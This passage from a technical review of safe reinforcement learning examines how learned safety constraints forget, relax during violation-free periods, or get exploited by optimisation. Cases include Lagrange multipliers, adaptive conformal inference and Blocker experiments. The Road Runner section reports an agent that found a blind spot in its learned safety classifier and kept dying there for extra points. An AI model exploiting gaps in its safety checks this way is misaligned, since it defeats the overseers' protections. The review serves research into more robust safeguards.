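Saunders and colleagues tested whether forgetting was the cause. In their version of Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. This is harmless in the ordinary game, but they chose it because it is easy to recognise. At first a human blocked every attempt, and then the learned Blocker took over.

They compared this arrangement with an agent that lost its protection after the human phase. Nothing then stopped the agent from causing catastrophes, but it was penalized for each one. The penalty exceeded the best possible score for an episode by 46 points, so no gain in score could outweigh a catastrophe. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

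Two explanations were plausible. The agent chose its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it might occasionally have picked a very unlikely one, or continued training might have been undoing the lesson. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues turned random choice and learning on and off independently in the agent that the Blocker still protected, and counted the catastrophes it attempted.

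| Attempted catastrophes per episode in Pong | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks actions at random by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always picks the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With the randomness removed but learning still on, the rate rose to about one attempt in 13 episodes, perhaps because an agent without randomness takes a bad action every time it ranks that action first. Only switching off learning brought the rate down. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking the forbidden action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten.

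Those swings also limit what we can conclude from the zero in the table. A frozen network keeps whatever estimate it had when learning stopped, so one frozen during a bad swing would presumably have done much worse. The experiment does show that the network could represent the lesson and that continued updates kept disturbing it. The agent was also an extreme case, because its algorithm, A3C, has no replay buffer and learns only from its latest experience.

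The Blocker held throughout, because it was a separate network that nobody retrained while the agent learned. It stopped every attempt in Pong, even by an agent that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. (Its failures in *Road Runner* had a different cause, gaps in what it had learned to recognise.)

Freezing the Blocker isn't an option if the constraint has to keep learning, and fresh examples of danger become very expensive once the agent behaves well. Saunders and colleagues calculated the human labour as:

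> labelling time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Examples of danger are quickest to collect early in training, which is a good reason to keep them. In Pong, the human needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and an untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, attempts fell to about 1 in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days.

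### When the constraint itself forgets

In Pong, the policy forgot, but the constraint stayed intact because the Blocker still classified the same actions as dangerous, so this isn't erosion by the definition used here. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, found that a learned constraint can also be forgotten, which they called "constraint forgetting".

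Their setting is inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the unstated constraints they follow. For example, a careful driver keeps a certain distance from other cars, though nobody has written that distance down. The method assumes that the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows, so a policy that earns more has probably broken the constraint somewhere.

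The system trains a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint, then trains a network to distinguish states in the demonstrations from states the policy visited. The new constraint treats states that only the policy visits as possibly unsafe. The system then retrains the policy under this constraint, and the cycle repeats.

Peng and Billard illustrate the problem with a rectangular obstacle:

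- In the first round, the policy cuts through the left part of the obstacle. No demonstration goes there, so the network marks that part as forbidden.
- In the second round, the policy keeps out of the left part, which therefore supplies no data. Noise in training can then make the network permit it again.
- By the third round, the policy follows almost the same path as the expert. The network trains on nearly identical states with opposite labels, and the conflict changes the rest of its map more or less at random.

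In one real case, a network trained with an earlier method, maximum entropy constraint learning, had identified most of a forbidden area by round 18. By round 26, the policy had come close to the demonstrations, and the network no longer recognized part of that area as forbidden. In round 30, the policy moved left and broke the true constraint. This is erosion in the strict sense because the true constraint never changed.

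One remedy is to keep a memory of representative forbidden states. After each round, the system ranks the states it has just classified as forbidden by confidence and stores the top fifth to half, depending on the task. It trains on these states again in every later round.

They tested the memory in three simulated tasks, with five runs each, and measured how well the learned forbidden area overlapped the true one. The memory helped most with an irregular obstacle, where the version without it was still oscillating after two million training steps. It made little difference for a robot that only had to stay on one side of a straight wall. A simple boundary may be harder to forget because data from anywhere along it help determine the whole line.

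If the network forbids a harmless area with high confidence, the memory can preserve that mistake, because its labels come from the network's judgement and not from observed harm. Peng and Billard store only the most confident cases, partly to keep the forbidden area from growing too large.

### A database of mistakes

A more literal remedy is to record each disastrous action in a table and never allow it again. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, added such a table to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Before the agent acts, the system removes every action that the table lists for the current state. The table doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still blocks these actions if the policy forgets to avoid them.

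They tested it in LavaGrid, a small grid world where an agent earned 10 for reaching a goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. The lava was usually absent and could appear in a huge number of arrangements, some far rarer than others. The agent with the table never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. It was also the only one to converge quickly on the best policy. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stand still, probably because repeated losses of 1,000 made any movement look too risky. Quessy and colleagues saw the same paralysis when their safe set shrank.

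A table is also easy to share. Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. In a warehouse, a shared table could let the whole fleet learn from one robot's near miss.

LavaGrid suits a table unusually well because its designers made each lava arrangement a separate kind of event, so a network's ability to generalise had little value. They also assumed that the agent learns at once which action was the mistake. In practice, the fatal choice may come many steps before the crash, as when a car enters a bend too fast. In a continuous world, the same state almost never recurs, so a table of exact matches would block almost nothing. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining a table with a network that generalises, though the network could again let old mistakes through.

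### Do current methods still forget?

The most direct recent evidence that a learner's own progress can cause forgetting comes from language models trained on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied small models that learned logic puzzles, mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Once the model had mastered a problem, all its answers were correct and none scored above average, so the problem no longer affected training, much as a danger no longer affects a learner's training once the learner avoids it.

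To isolate the effect, they collected successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained two fresh copies of the model on them, one in the original order and the other in random order. They then measured how far the success rate on each problem had fallen from its best level. This loss was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and subject. In the worst case, a programming task, it averaged 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 with random order. Both copies were trained on the same answers, so only the order can explain the difference.

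Replaying old successes reduced the loss in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, although final accuracy rose in three and fell in three. In full reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues report less forgetting with replay and equal or better final accuracy. Their experiments don't test safety rewards, but if one were scored the same way, a model that refused every harmful request in a group would get no further training signal from that group.

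Designers of safety methods still plan for the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* warns that a safety critic can forget earlier failures as a walking robot improves and falls less often. The method keeps unsafe cases in a separate buffer and draws a fixed share of every batch from it, as the fear model did. The main experiments vary how far ahead the critic predicts but always use the buffer, so they can't show how much it contributes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. A monitor detects unsafe passages in the model's own reasoning, and the system stores them for further training.

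A critic may also rate danger too low for reasons other than forgetting. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared estimated with actual cost in two established safe-learning methods and found consistent underestimates, which they attribute to a statistical effect. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently off by 2, equally often up or down. An algorithm that picks the lower estimate gets 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, an average of 9. This bias makes actions look safer than they are, even when every unsafe case is still in the data.

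Gao and colleagues also use a memory of unsafe states, and add a cost to any state that resembles one of them. This kept total cost within its limit throughout training in four simulated running tasks. Adding the same cost to every state worked worse, and an extra cost of 5 led to more violations than one of 3. But the memory holds only unsafe states from the previous round of training, to keep it relevant to the current policy. After a long safe period it would hold few states, so it offers weak protection against the avoidance loop.

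The recent work makes it likely that the loop persists in current methods, at least where nothing deliberately keeps old cases in training. The size of its effect on learned safety limits is less certain. The clearest tests on dangers are still those in *Adventure Seeker*, Pong and the obstacle task, all small simulations from before 2025.

### The limits of a permanent danger store

Storing every mistake is manageable while dangers are rare, but a system that runs for years has to delete some of them. Shperberg and colleagues suggest removing mistakes that the agent seldom encounters, since a better policy may never come near them. But an entry may go unused because the agent has learned to avoid that situation. Deleting it could restart the cycle of learning and forgetting, because only the policy, which is prone to forgetting, would then prevent the mistake. They also mention a Bloom filter,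 a compact record that sometimes reports an item it never stored but never misses one it did. A full filter would block some safe actions, but it would still block every known danger.

Old entries can also stop being true. Suppose the warehouse robot has near misses at a moderate speed because its tyres are worn. The same speed may be safe with new tyres, but a permanent store would keep the limit low and make the hot stove effect permanent. Outdated entries in the safe buffer are more dangerous, because passes that were harmless on good tyres become misleading once the tyres wear. Recording the conditions with each case, such as the load and the date of the last tyre change, would let engineers retire entries because conditions have changed, not just because the entries have gone unused.

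Training the policy directly on stored experience causes another problem. PPO and similar algorithms are designed for data from the current policy, and Nolle and colleagues explain that old data may move their updates in the wrong direction. Coursey and colleagues found that replaying stored experience gave the lowest final reward of the methods they tried with PPO. A separate danger classifier largely avoids this problem, because a crash remains a valid example of a crash whichever policy caused it.

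Balanced training also changes what the classifier's score means. If 1 case in 100,000 is dangerous but half the training cases are, the score overstates the odds of danger by a factor of about 100,000. For an otherwise accurate classifier, a score of 0.5 means a real risk of about 1 in 100,000. The warehouse robot's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a score of about 0.99. If an engineer set the threshold at 0.001 instead, the robot would hardly move, because any action with a risk above about 1 in 100 million would be forbidden.

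No store contains dangers the system has never encountered. A cautious data-collection policy widens this gap, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains for a bag-handling robot. If the training data come from a policy that optimizes only for safety, the robot may never grasp the bag. The critic then has almost no training examples of the bag being dragged along the table, the sort of action it will have to evaluate in use.

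Examples supplied from outside can partly make up for an agent's lack of experience with a danger. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) used a simulated sidewalk where dying ended the episode but gave the agent no penalty to learn from. They showed the agent a few image sequences of the danger and gave it an internal penalty when its own recent views resembled them. The agent learned to avoid death without having to experience it first. Changing how close the resemblance had to be to trigger the penalty produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders.

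## Do self-adjusting limits relax when nothing goes wrong?

A learned limit can loosen during a period without violations even if the system forgets nothing. Some update rules relax the limit slightly after each step without a violation and tighten it after a violation, so that the long-run violation rate matches the designer's target. The Lagrange multiplier works this way in much of safe reinforcement learning, and adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error margins around predictions in the same way.

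### A price that falls to zero

A common way to keep the expected cost J within its budget d is to charge the policy for cost, so that training maximises reward minus λ times cost. The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so training adjusts it after every round:

> λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

Here η is a step size. The price rises when measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it.

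Suppose η and d are both 0.1, and a run of accidents has pushed λ up to 5. The policy then behaves perfectly, so J is 0. Each update changes λ by 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01, so λ reaches zero after 500 updates. After that, training applies no safety penalty until accidents return.

The policy will probably change before that. An action that earns extra reward r at an expected cost c is worth taking when r > λc, or c < r/λ. So r/λ works like the danger threshold τ, and it grows as λ falls. If a shortcut earns an extra 2 and has an expected cost of 1, it loses 3 overall while λ is 5. After 300 quiet updates, λ is 2 and the shortcut breaks even. After any more quiet updates, training favours the shortcut, even though the estimate of its danger is as accurate as before.

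Once the policy takes the shortcut, unsafe behavior exceeds the limit and the penalty multiplier rises again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such oscillations, or a slow recovery from exceeding the limit, in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots reach goals among hazards. They explained the pattern with control theory. The multiplier adds up all past excesses and shortfalls, which engineers call integral control. It keeps falling for as long as unsafe behavior stays below the limit, so the penalty is weakest just as the policy starts to break the constraint.

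Their remedy borrows the PID controller, a standard device in engineering, and calculates the price from three terms:

> λ = max(0, K_P(J − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D)

I is the running total that the ordinary multiplier uses, D is any rise in cost since the last round, and the K values set the strength of each term. The first term responds to the current excess, while the D term can raise the multiplier before cost reaches the limit. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the first term damped most of the oscillation in cost and the D term removed the overshoot. A larger step size for the ordinary multiplier also stopped the oscillation in cost, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

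The PID version reacts to danger faster, but the effect of past danger doesn't last any longer. In a quiet period the running total still shrinks, and the negative proportional term lowers the penalty further. A faster reaction helps when harm builds up in many small amounts that give some warning, but a single fatal collision may have no rising trend before it.

Later tests were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drove to a goal among hazards, the PID version had a lower mean cost than an unconstrained learner (13.7 against 19.9) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 68). The paper's own method, which adds the unspent safety budget to the agent's observations, had a mean of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of zero.

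A multiplier also raises the penalty only after violations occur. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, used a multiplier method as a baseline in a task where a cart balances a pole. It averaged 99 violations, compared with 74 for the same kind of learner without a constraint.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A warehouse robot that predicts where a worker will be in half a second needs a margin around its prediction. Conformal inference sets this margin from past errors. Suppose the robot has recorded 999 errors, each the distance between a predicted and an actual position. If conditions stay the same, the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it exceeds the 990th smallest past error is 1 per cent, so the robot can use that past error as its margin.

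This works with any predictor, however crude, but the order of the errors must carry no information. That condition fails if the new shift walks faster, or if people react to the robot. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore let the margin correct itself. They replace the fixed target α with a working level αₜ and update it after every prediction:

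> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. The margin at time t covers a share 1 − αₜ of past errors, so a higher αₜ means a narrower margin. With a target miss rate of 1 per cent, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.99γ and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01γ, so one miss offsets 99 steps without one.

Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005 in their experiments. At that value, 2,000 quiet steps raise αₜ from 0.01 to 0.11, and the margin then covers only 89 per cent of past errors. After 19,800 quiet steps, αₜ reaches 1. The rule keeps loosening until errors return, because just above 1 the method predicts an empty range, which no outcome can fall inside.

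The proof of the method's guarantee depends on this. When αₜ is below 0 the margin is infinite and no error can occur, and when it is above 1 an error is certain, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates then gives, for any sequence of data whatsoever:

> | (errors in T steps)/T − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the numbers above, the same argument puts the number of errors in 100,000 steps between 801 and 1,003. The upper limit is the protection a safety engineer wants, but the lower limit means that the rule is certain to produce at least 801 errors, however good the predictor is.

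A prediction error doesn't always put someone at risk, since a worker who leaves the predicted area may have stepped away from the robot. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) counted actual violations in simulated control tasks designed so that better performance pushed the system towards breaking the constraint. In one task, a car climbing a hill, the standard rule led to violations in 0.89 per cent of steps at a target of 1 per cent, and in 5.98 per cent at a target of 10 per cent. The rate stayed below the target but rose with it, as one would expect if the controller uses most of the violations it is allowed.

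This trade-off works well when errors are frequent and mild. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, with a target of 5 per cent failed grasps. Their rule set the belt's speed from the recent failure rate and kept failures within the target while the robot still picked many items. Failed grasps are common enough to provide constant feedback, and a belt slow enough to prevent them all would waste time. Collisions with people are too rare to provide that feedback, and preventing them all is worth the lost time.

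### Robots among moving obstacles

Motion-planning researchers took up the adaptive rule soon after its publication. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, applied it to a simulated drone that dodges a flying frisbee. They aimed to keep the drone safe with high probability at every moment, but their theorem covers only the average over time. The drone replanned 20 times a second, so a target error rate of 2.5 per cent allows an average of one prediction error every two seconds. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this kind of time-averaged guarantee as weaker than the standard one.

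At that target, the planner found a workable path in 83.8 per cent of 1,000 simulations and avoided the frisbee in 99.2 per cent of those. An older, more cautious method avoided the frisbee whenever it found a path, but kept the drone about five times as far away on average. The few collisions don't show that looser targets cause collisions, because the drone had none at a target of 5 per cent.

Lekeufack and colleagues give a clearer example of how an average can mislead. They apply the update directly to decisions instead of to prediction margins:

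> λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here λ sets how aggressively the system acts, unlike in the previous rule, ℓₜ is the latest loss and ε is the acceptable average loss. Their simulated robot crossed a busy area among recorded pedestrians, and the rule aimed to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. At the slowest learning rate they tested, the average was 3.3 metres, but the robot still collided with someone because long stretches in the open offset one close encounter in the average. At faster learning rates it never came closer than 1.1 metres to anyone, though the test covered only one scene.

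The method also assumes that some cautious setting will bring losses down within a fixed number of steps, whatever happens. Stopping the robot doesn't always meet this condition. In the same simulation, pedestrians sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped because its prediction margins left no free path.

Several methods from 2026 change how the rule tightens or how far it can relax. Wu and colleagues say the standard rule's main weakness is "severity-blindness", meaning that it takes the same step after a near miss as after a catastrophe. Their version replaces errₜ with errₜ × (1 + βc), where c is the severity of the violation from 0 to 1. With a target of 1 per cent and β set to 10, the worst possible violation would offset 1,099 quiet steps instead of 99. On the hill-climbing task with a 1 per cent target, violations fell from 0.89 to 0.30 per cent of steps, and task performance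 got slightly worse. However, a quiet step still loosens the margin as much as before, and the rule can respond to a severe violation only after it happens.

Huriot and colleagues use this method to adjust a safety filter. After enough correct predictions, the filter's extra margin for error falls to zero, but a fixed minimum margin remains. In a simulated driving task, the adaptive filter entered unsafe states in about 20 of 1,000 steps at a target of 10 per cent, compared with 140 for a fixed threshold, though it reached fewer goals. An adjustable limit can therefore be safer than a fixed one. But the filter checks each danger estimate against a learned estimate made one step later, and the count of unsafe states also relies on that learned estimate. If the network wrongly rates a place as safe at both steps, the filter will not detect the error and the unsafe state will not be counted.

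*CoSMO* (2026), a method for robot navigation, bounds the chance of a violation at each step under assumptions about its errors, then averages these bounds over time. The long-run result therefore still allows uneven risk. For example, a robot could stay within such an average bound even if almost all its violations involved workers crouching in one aisle.

### What a quiet record can prove

Both update rules treat a quiet step as a reason to relax. To see how much evidence it provides, suppose that every trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the highest p at which a clean record would still have a 5 per cent chance:

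> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A thousand clean trials support an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, and it takes about 3,000 to support the warehouse robot's tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

A learner that keeps only its latest 1,000 trials can never support a bound below 0.3 per cent, even after a million clean trials. The frisbee planner used only its last 30 measurements. Under stable conditions, a new error exceeds the largest of the previous 30 once in 31 times, or 3.2 per cent, so those measurements alone could not justify the 2.5 per cent target. A running count of all trials would take almost no storage, but old trials are relevant only if the machine and its surroundings haven't changed.

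Engineers also have to decide what counts as a trial. The warehouse robot's danger estimate is about what happens when someone steps into its path, so passes where nobody does don't test it. If someone steps out once in 500 passes, 10,000 clean passes contain only about 20 real trials and support a bound of about 14 per cent. The robot would need about 1.5 million clean passes to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. A multiplier would keep falling throughout, because it responds only to measured cost.

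Trials inside the old limit also provide little evidence about actions just outside it. If the robot has never exceeded 1.0 metre per second, it has no trials at 1.2, so the upper bound on its failure rate at that speed is 100 per cent. Any conclusion about the higher speed needs an assumption about how quickly danger increases, such as the Lipschitz constant in SafeOpt. The distance remaining after each emergency stop is better evidence than a count of clean passes, because it can show the margin shrinking before a collision. People don't always treat near misses as warnings, as the evidence from human organisations will show.

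The rule of three also assumes someone fixes the number of trials in advance. A robot that waits for its first run of 1,000 clean trials will eventually get one, even if its true failure rate is well above 0.3 per cent. Repeated checks of this kind need sequential tests, which the section on detection covers.

### Average and worst-case targets

Defenders of these rules can reply that relaxing in quiet periods is correct if the operator has chosen to limit only the average rate of violations. On this view, a factory that accepts 5 per cent failed grasps and sees only 1 per cent should speed up its belt. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that allowing small violations for a large gain in performance is common in practice. Wu and colleagues add that guaranteeing no violations usually requires an accurate model and stable surroundings, which many real systems lack.

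This reply seems right, and if so, the fault is in the choice of target. An average budget allows more violations later if a month passes with few. That makes sense for dropped parcels but not for injured workers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend judging some systems by the worst-case user or object instead of the average, and counting violations of each constraint separately.

Lowering the target for the average error rate doesn't solve the problem. At a target of one error in a million steps, a single error offsets 999,999 steps without one. With a γ of 0.005, a thousand error-free steps would raise αₜ by only 0.000005. The limit would hardly move until an error occurred, so its safety would depend almost entirely on where the designer initially set it.

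Another option is to bound the risk of a whole run. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) seeks a high probability that the system avoids every unsafe state throughout the run. The simplest way is to divide the allowed risk among the steps. For a run of 1,000 steps with a total risk of 1 per cent, each step gets 0.001 per cent. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with clean trials alone would take about 300,000 of them. Adding up the risk of every step can be very cautious, so the paper also considers a more efficient bound for sequences of predictions.

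Cao and colleagues let precautions relax while the outer boundary stays fixed. Their system, AutoSafe, blends the learned action with one from a safe controller that engineers have certified in advance:

> action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × safe action

The weight w depends on how close the system is to the boundary. Well inside the boundary, w falls as the agent learns to stay safe, which gives the agent more freedom to pursue reward. At the boundary, w is always 1, however long the system has gone without a violation. AutoSafe had no violations in four simulated tasks with five runs each. A rival method adjusted a similar weight only to improve task performance and had no fixed trigger. Its violations rose sharply as the weight on the safe action fell.

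AutoSafe's boundary comes from a model of the machine's physics, and its protection depends on the quality of that model and of the safe controller. Engineers can often provide both for a cart or a drone. It's less clear what could replace them for a limit learned only from examples, such as a language model's refusals.

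## How does optimization find the gaps in a learned constraint?

A learned limit can fail even if neither the danger estimate nor the threshold has changed. Every such limit misclassifies some dangerous actions as safe. A policy in training tries many actions and keeps the ones with the highest reward, which are more likely than a random sample to include misclassified actions.

### A check that misses one in a hundred

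Suppose a danger check blocks 99 per cent of dangerous actions, and engineers test it on logged cases of which 1 in 100 is dangerous. Only 1 case in 10,000 is then both dangerous and permitted, so the check looks excellent. Now suppose a policy can choose among 1,000 dangerous actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one passes is:

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

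Suppose a learned check independently misses each of 1,000 dangerous actions with a probability of 1 per cent. On average, 10 of them pass. If dangerous actions earn more reward than safe ones, a search for the permitted action with the highest reward will almost always choose a dangerous action that passed. To reduce the chance that any dangerous action passes to 1 per cent, the check could miss only about 1 in 100,000.

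The result depends on dangerous actions tending to earn more reward. If reward were unrelated to danger and the policy also had 1,000 safe actions, the permitted action with the highest reward would be dangerous only about 1 time in 100. But in the warehouse, speed raises both deliveries and risk. The calculation also assumes independent errors, whereas a neural network gives similar actions similar scores. If the 1,000 dangerous actions behaved like 10 independent groups, the chance of a gap would fall to about 10 per cent, but any gap would be wider and easier to find.

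Noisy estimates cause the same problem. If the earlier example had ten actions instead of two, each with a true cost of 10 and an estimate equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the lowest estimate would be 8 in all but 1 of 1,024 cases. Gao and colleagues add that the error spreads, because training uses the estimate for the next state to update the estimate for the current one.

### The top right corner of *Road Runner*

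Saunders and colleagues saw a policy find a gap in a learned constraint. In their version of *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than on the second level. Their Blocker, trained on 20,000 labelled frames, stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were very low early in training.

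After about 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no protection. Videos showed the agent running along the top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't detect the danger.

The training setup encouraged the agent to find the corner. The agent received a penalty whenever the Blocker stopped it, but a death the Blocker missed brought no penalty and led to extra points. Deaths had spiked a few times earlier, but reward fell during those spikes. After the agent found the corner, deaths and reward rose together, which distinguishes an exploited gap from an ordinary failure.

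Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The original Blocker was fixed throughout the failed run, so it would have classified the corner the same way on the first frame as on the 16 millionth. The policy had changed, which increased exposure to an old error. This isn't erosion by the definition used here, and a fixed set of test cases would have shown no change. Gaps are not inevitable in simple cases, as no agent found one in Pong.

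### Retraining on the policy's own data

Saunders and colleagues suggest having humans label more actions as the agent's behaviour changes. Each retraining then depends on where the policy has been. In the earlier example of 1,000 dangerous actions, there are about 10 gaps. If each retraining closes only the gap that the policy has just used, the gaps run out after about 10 repairs, each of which may come only after an accident. If each retraining instead changes the network's errors so that a new 1 per cent of dangerous actions passes, the chance that at least one gap remains stays above 99.99 per cent. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

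Repair works best when harm is quick and visible, as it was in *Road Runner*. Engineers can also supply examples of harm without waiting for accidents. *SAFER* (2026), a planning method for self-driving cars, uses failures that its designers stage offline and an expert annotates. It then refits its predictive model online on the states the planner reaches.

Srinivasan and colleagues collected data in their practice environment in a more targeted way, choosing actions with an estimated danger just below the threshold to locate the boundary. They also trained the critic on data from policies it was already restraining. Data from earlier, reckless policies would have made cautious actions look dangerous, because a reckless move often followed them. But the critic's estimate for an action then depends on the critic blocking dangerous moves later. Their safety proof also requires the practice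 data to cover every state and action that occurs in the new task, and a policy trained on a new reward may well reach states and actions outside that data.

Retraining can widen a gap when harm is rare. Suppose the warehouse robot's limit wrongly allows 1.5 metres per second beside crouching workers, and each such pass has a 1 in 200 chance of an incident. The robot has a 61 per cent chance of making 100 passes without one. Retraining on those incident-free passes would lower the danger estimate at 1.5 metres per second, and probably at slightly higher speeds too. The constraint itself would erode because the policy exploited an old error and so produced misleading evidence.

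*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) covers a similar loop in language models. Researchers train a model to predict human preferences, optimize a policy against those predictions, collect new feedback and repeat. Overoptimization, in which the policy exploits quirks of the learned reward, tended to decrease over the rounds, but each round also improved the policy less. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. If safety constraints behave similarly, engineers may have to reset the policy as well as retrain the constraint.

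Keeping a learned constraint fixed avoids misleading updates but leaves its original gaps open. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) froze a group of pre-trained safety critics while a new policy learned to reach different goals. With the best settings, each training run had between 0 and 27 mistakes in a cart-and-pole task and at most 7 with a simulated drone. The number depended strongly on the pre-training. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates diverged sharply just before the mistake, a sign that their training had barely covered that situation. The researchers suggest using this divergence to decide when the safety policy should take over.

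### Overestimating danger on purpose

The main defence is to make the constraint more pessimistic about actions it has little data on. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, Q(s,a). The critic minimises:

> α × (average Q for stored actions − average Q for the policy's actions) + ½ × average (Q − target)²

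The target is the danger implied by recorded outcomes and the critic's estimate for the next state. The first part lowers the estimates for actions in the replay buffer and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. The number α sets how strongly it does so. If every action has its own separate estimate, setting the derivative to zero gives:

> Q(s,a) = target + α × (π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1)

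Here π is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and μ is the action's share of the stored data for that state. Suppose the policy chooses an action half the time, but the action makes up only 5 per cent of the data. The ratio π/μ is 10, so with α at 0.01 the estimated danger rises by 0.09. This adds the most caution for actions that the policy chooses far more often than they appear in the data, which is where selection is most likely to find gaps.

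The extra caution fades as the policy repeats the action, because the action fills more of the buffer, the ratio approaches 1, and the estimate comes to depend on recorded outcomes alone. That is appropriate when 100 uneventful tries are good evidence of safety, which they are not for the robot beside the crouching worker.

Before each move, the system draws up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger, even if that estimate is above the threshold. The threshold tightens when the previous round of training had more failures. After a round without failures, it returns to a fixed maximum, so a long run of such rounds can't keep loosening it.

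Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most:

> χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γA/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, χ is the failure probability the designer tolerates, ζ is the error from estimating past failures with a limited sample, and Δ is the average overestimate. The discount factor γ gives later events less weight, δ limits how much one update can change the policy, and A measures how much the new policy's actions could change the danger in the worst state.

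The last term can be large even when δ and A are small. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.0001 and A at 0.01, it comes to 1.4, and an upper limit on a probability is useless if it exceeds 1. An overestimate Δ of 0.014 would cancel the term. But nobody can measure Δ without knowing the true danger, so the proof is more useful for explaining why overestimation helps than for certifying a particular robot.

In five simulated tasks, including walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Failures still occurred with χ set to zero, because the critic is inaccurate early in training and needs examples of failure to learn from. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved that, if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, total failures grow no faster than the square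 root of the amount of experience. Tightening the limit over time therefore improves their guarantee.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) supports the basic idea. Greater pessimism made its learner satisfy the constraint more reliably during training. The same method improved a real race car's performance while keeping the car within the constraint.

### A penalty for uncertainty

Some systems learn a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to, and plan by searching through its predictions. The search can then favour plans whose danger the model underestimates. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called CAP that adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost:

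> expected total of (predicted cost + κ × uncertainty) ≤ C

C is the cost budget and κ sets the strength of the penalty. For a world with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, they proved that a large enough penalty makes every policy that meets this budget also meet the true one, with probability 1 − δ. The uncertainty of an action tried n times in a state is:

> u = √( |S|/(8n) × ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

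A slightly larger version covers every policy used during training, so the guarantee doesn't have to wait until learning is complete.

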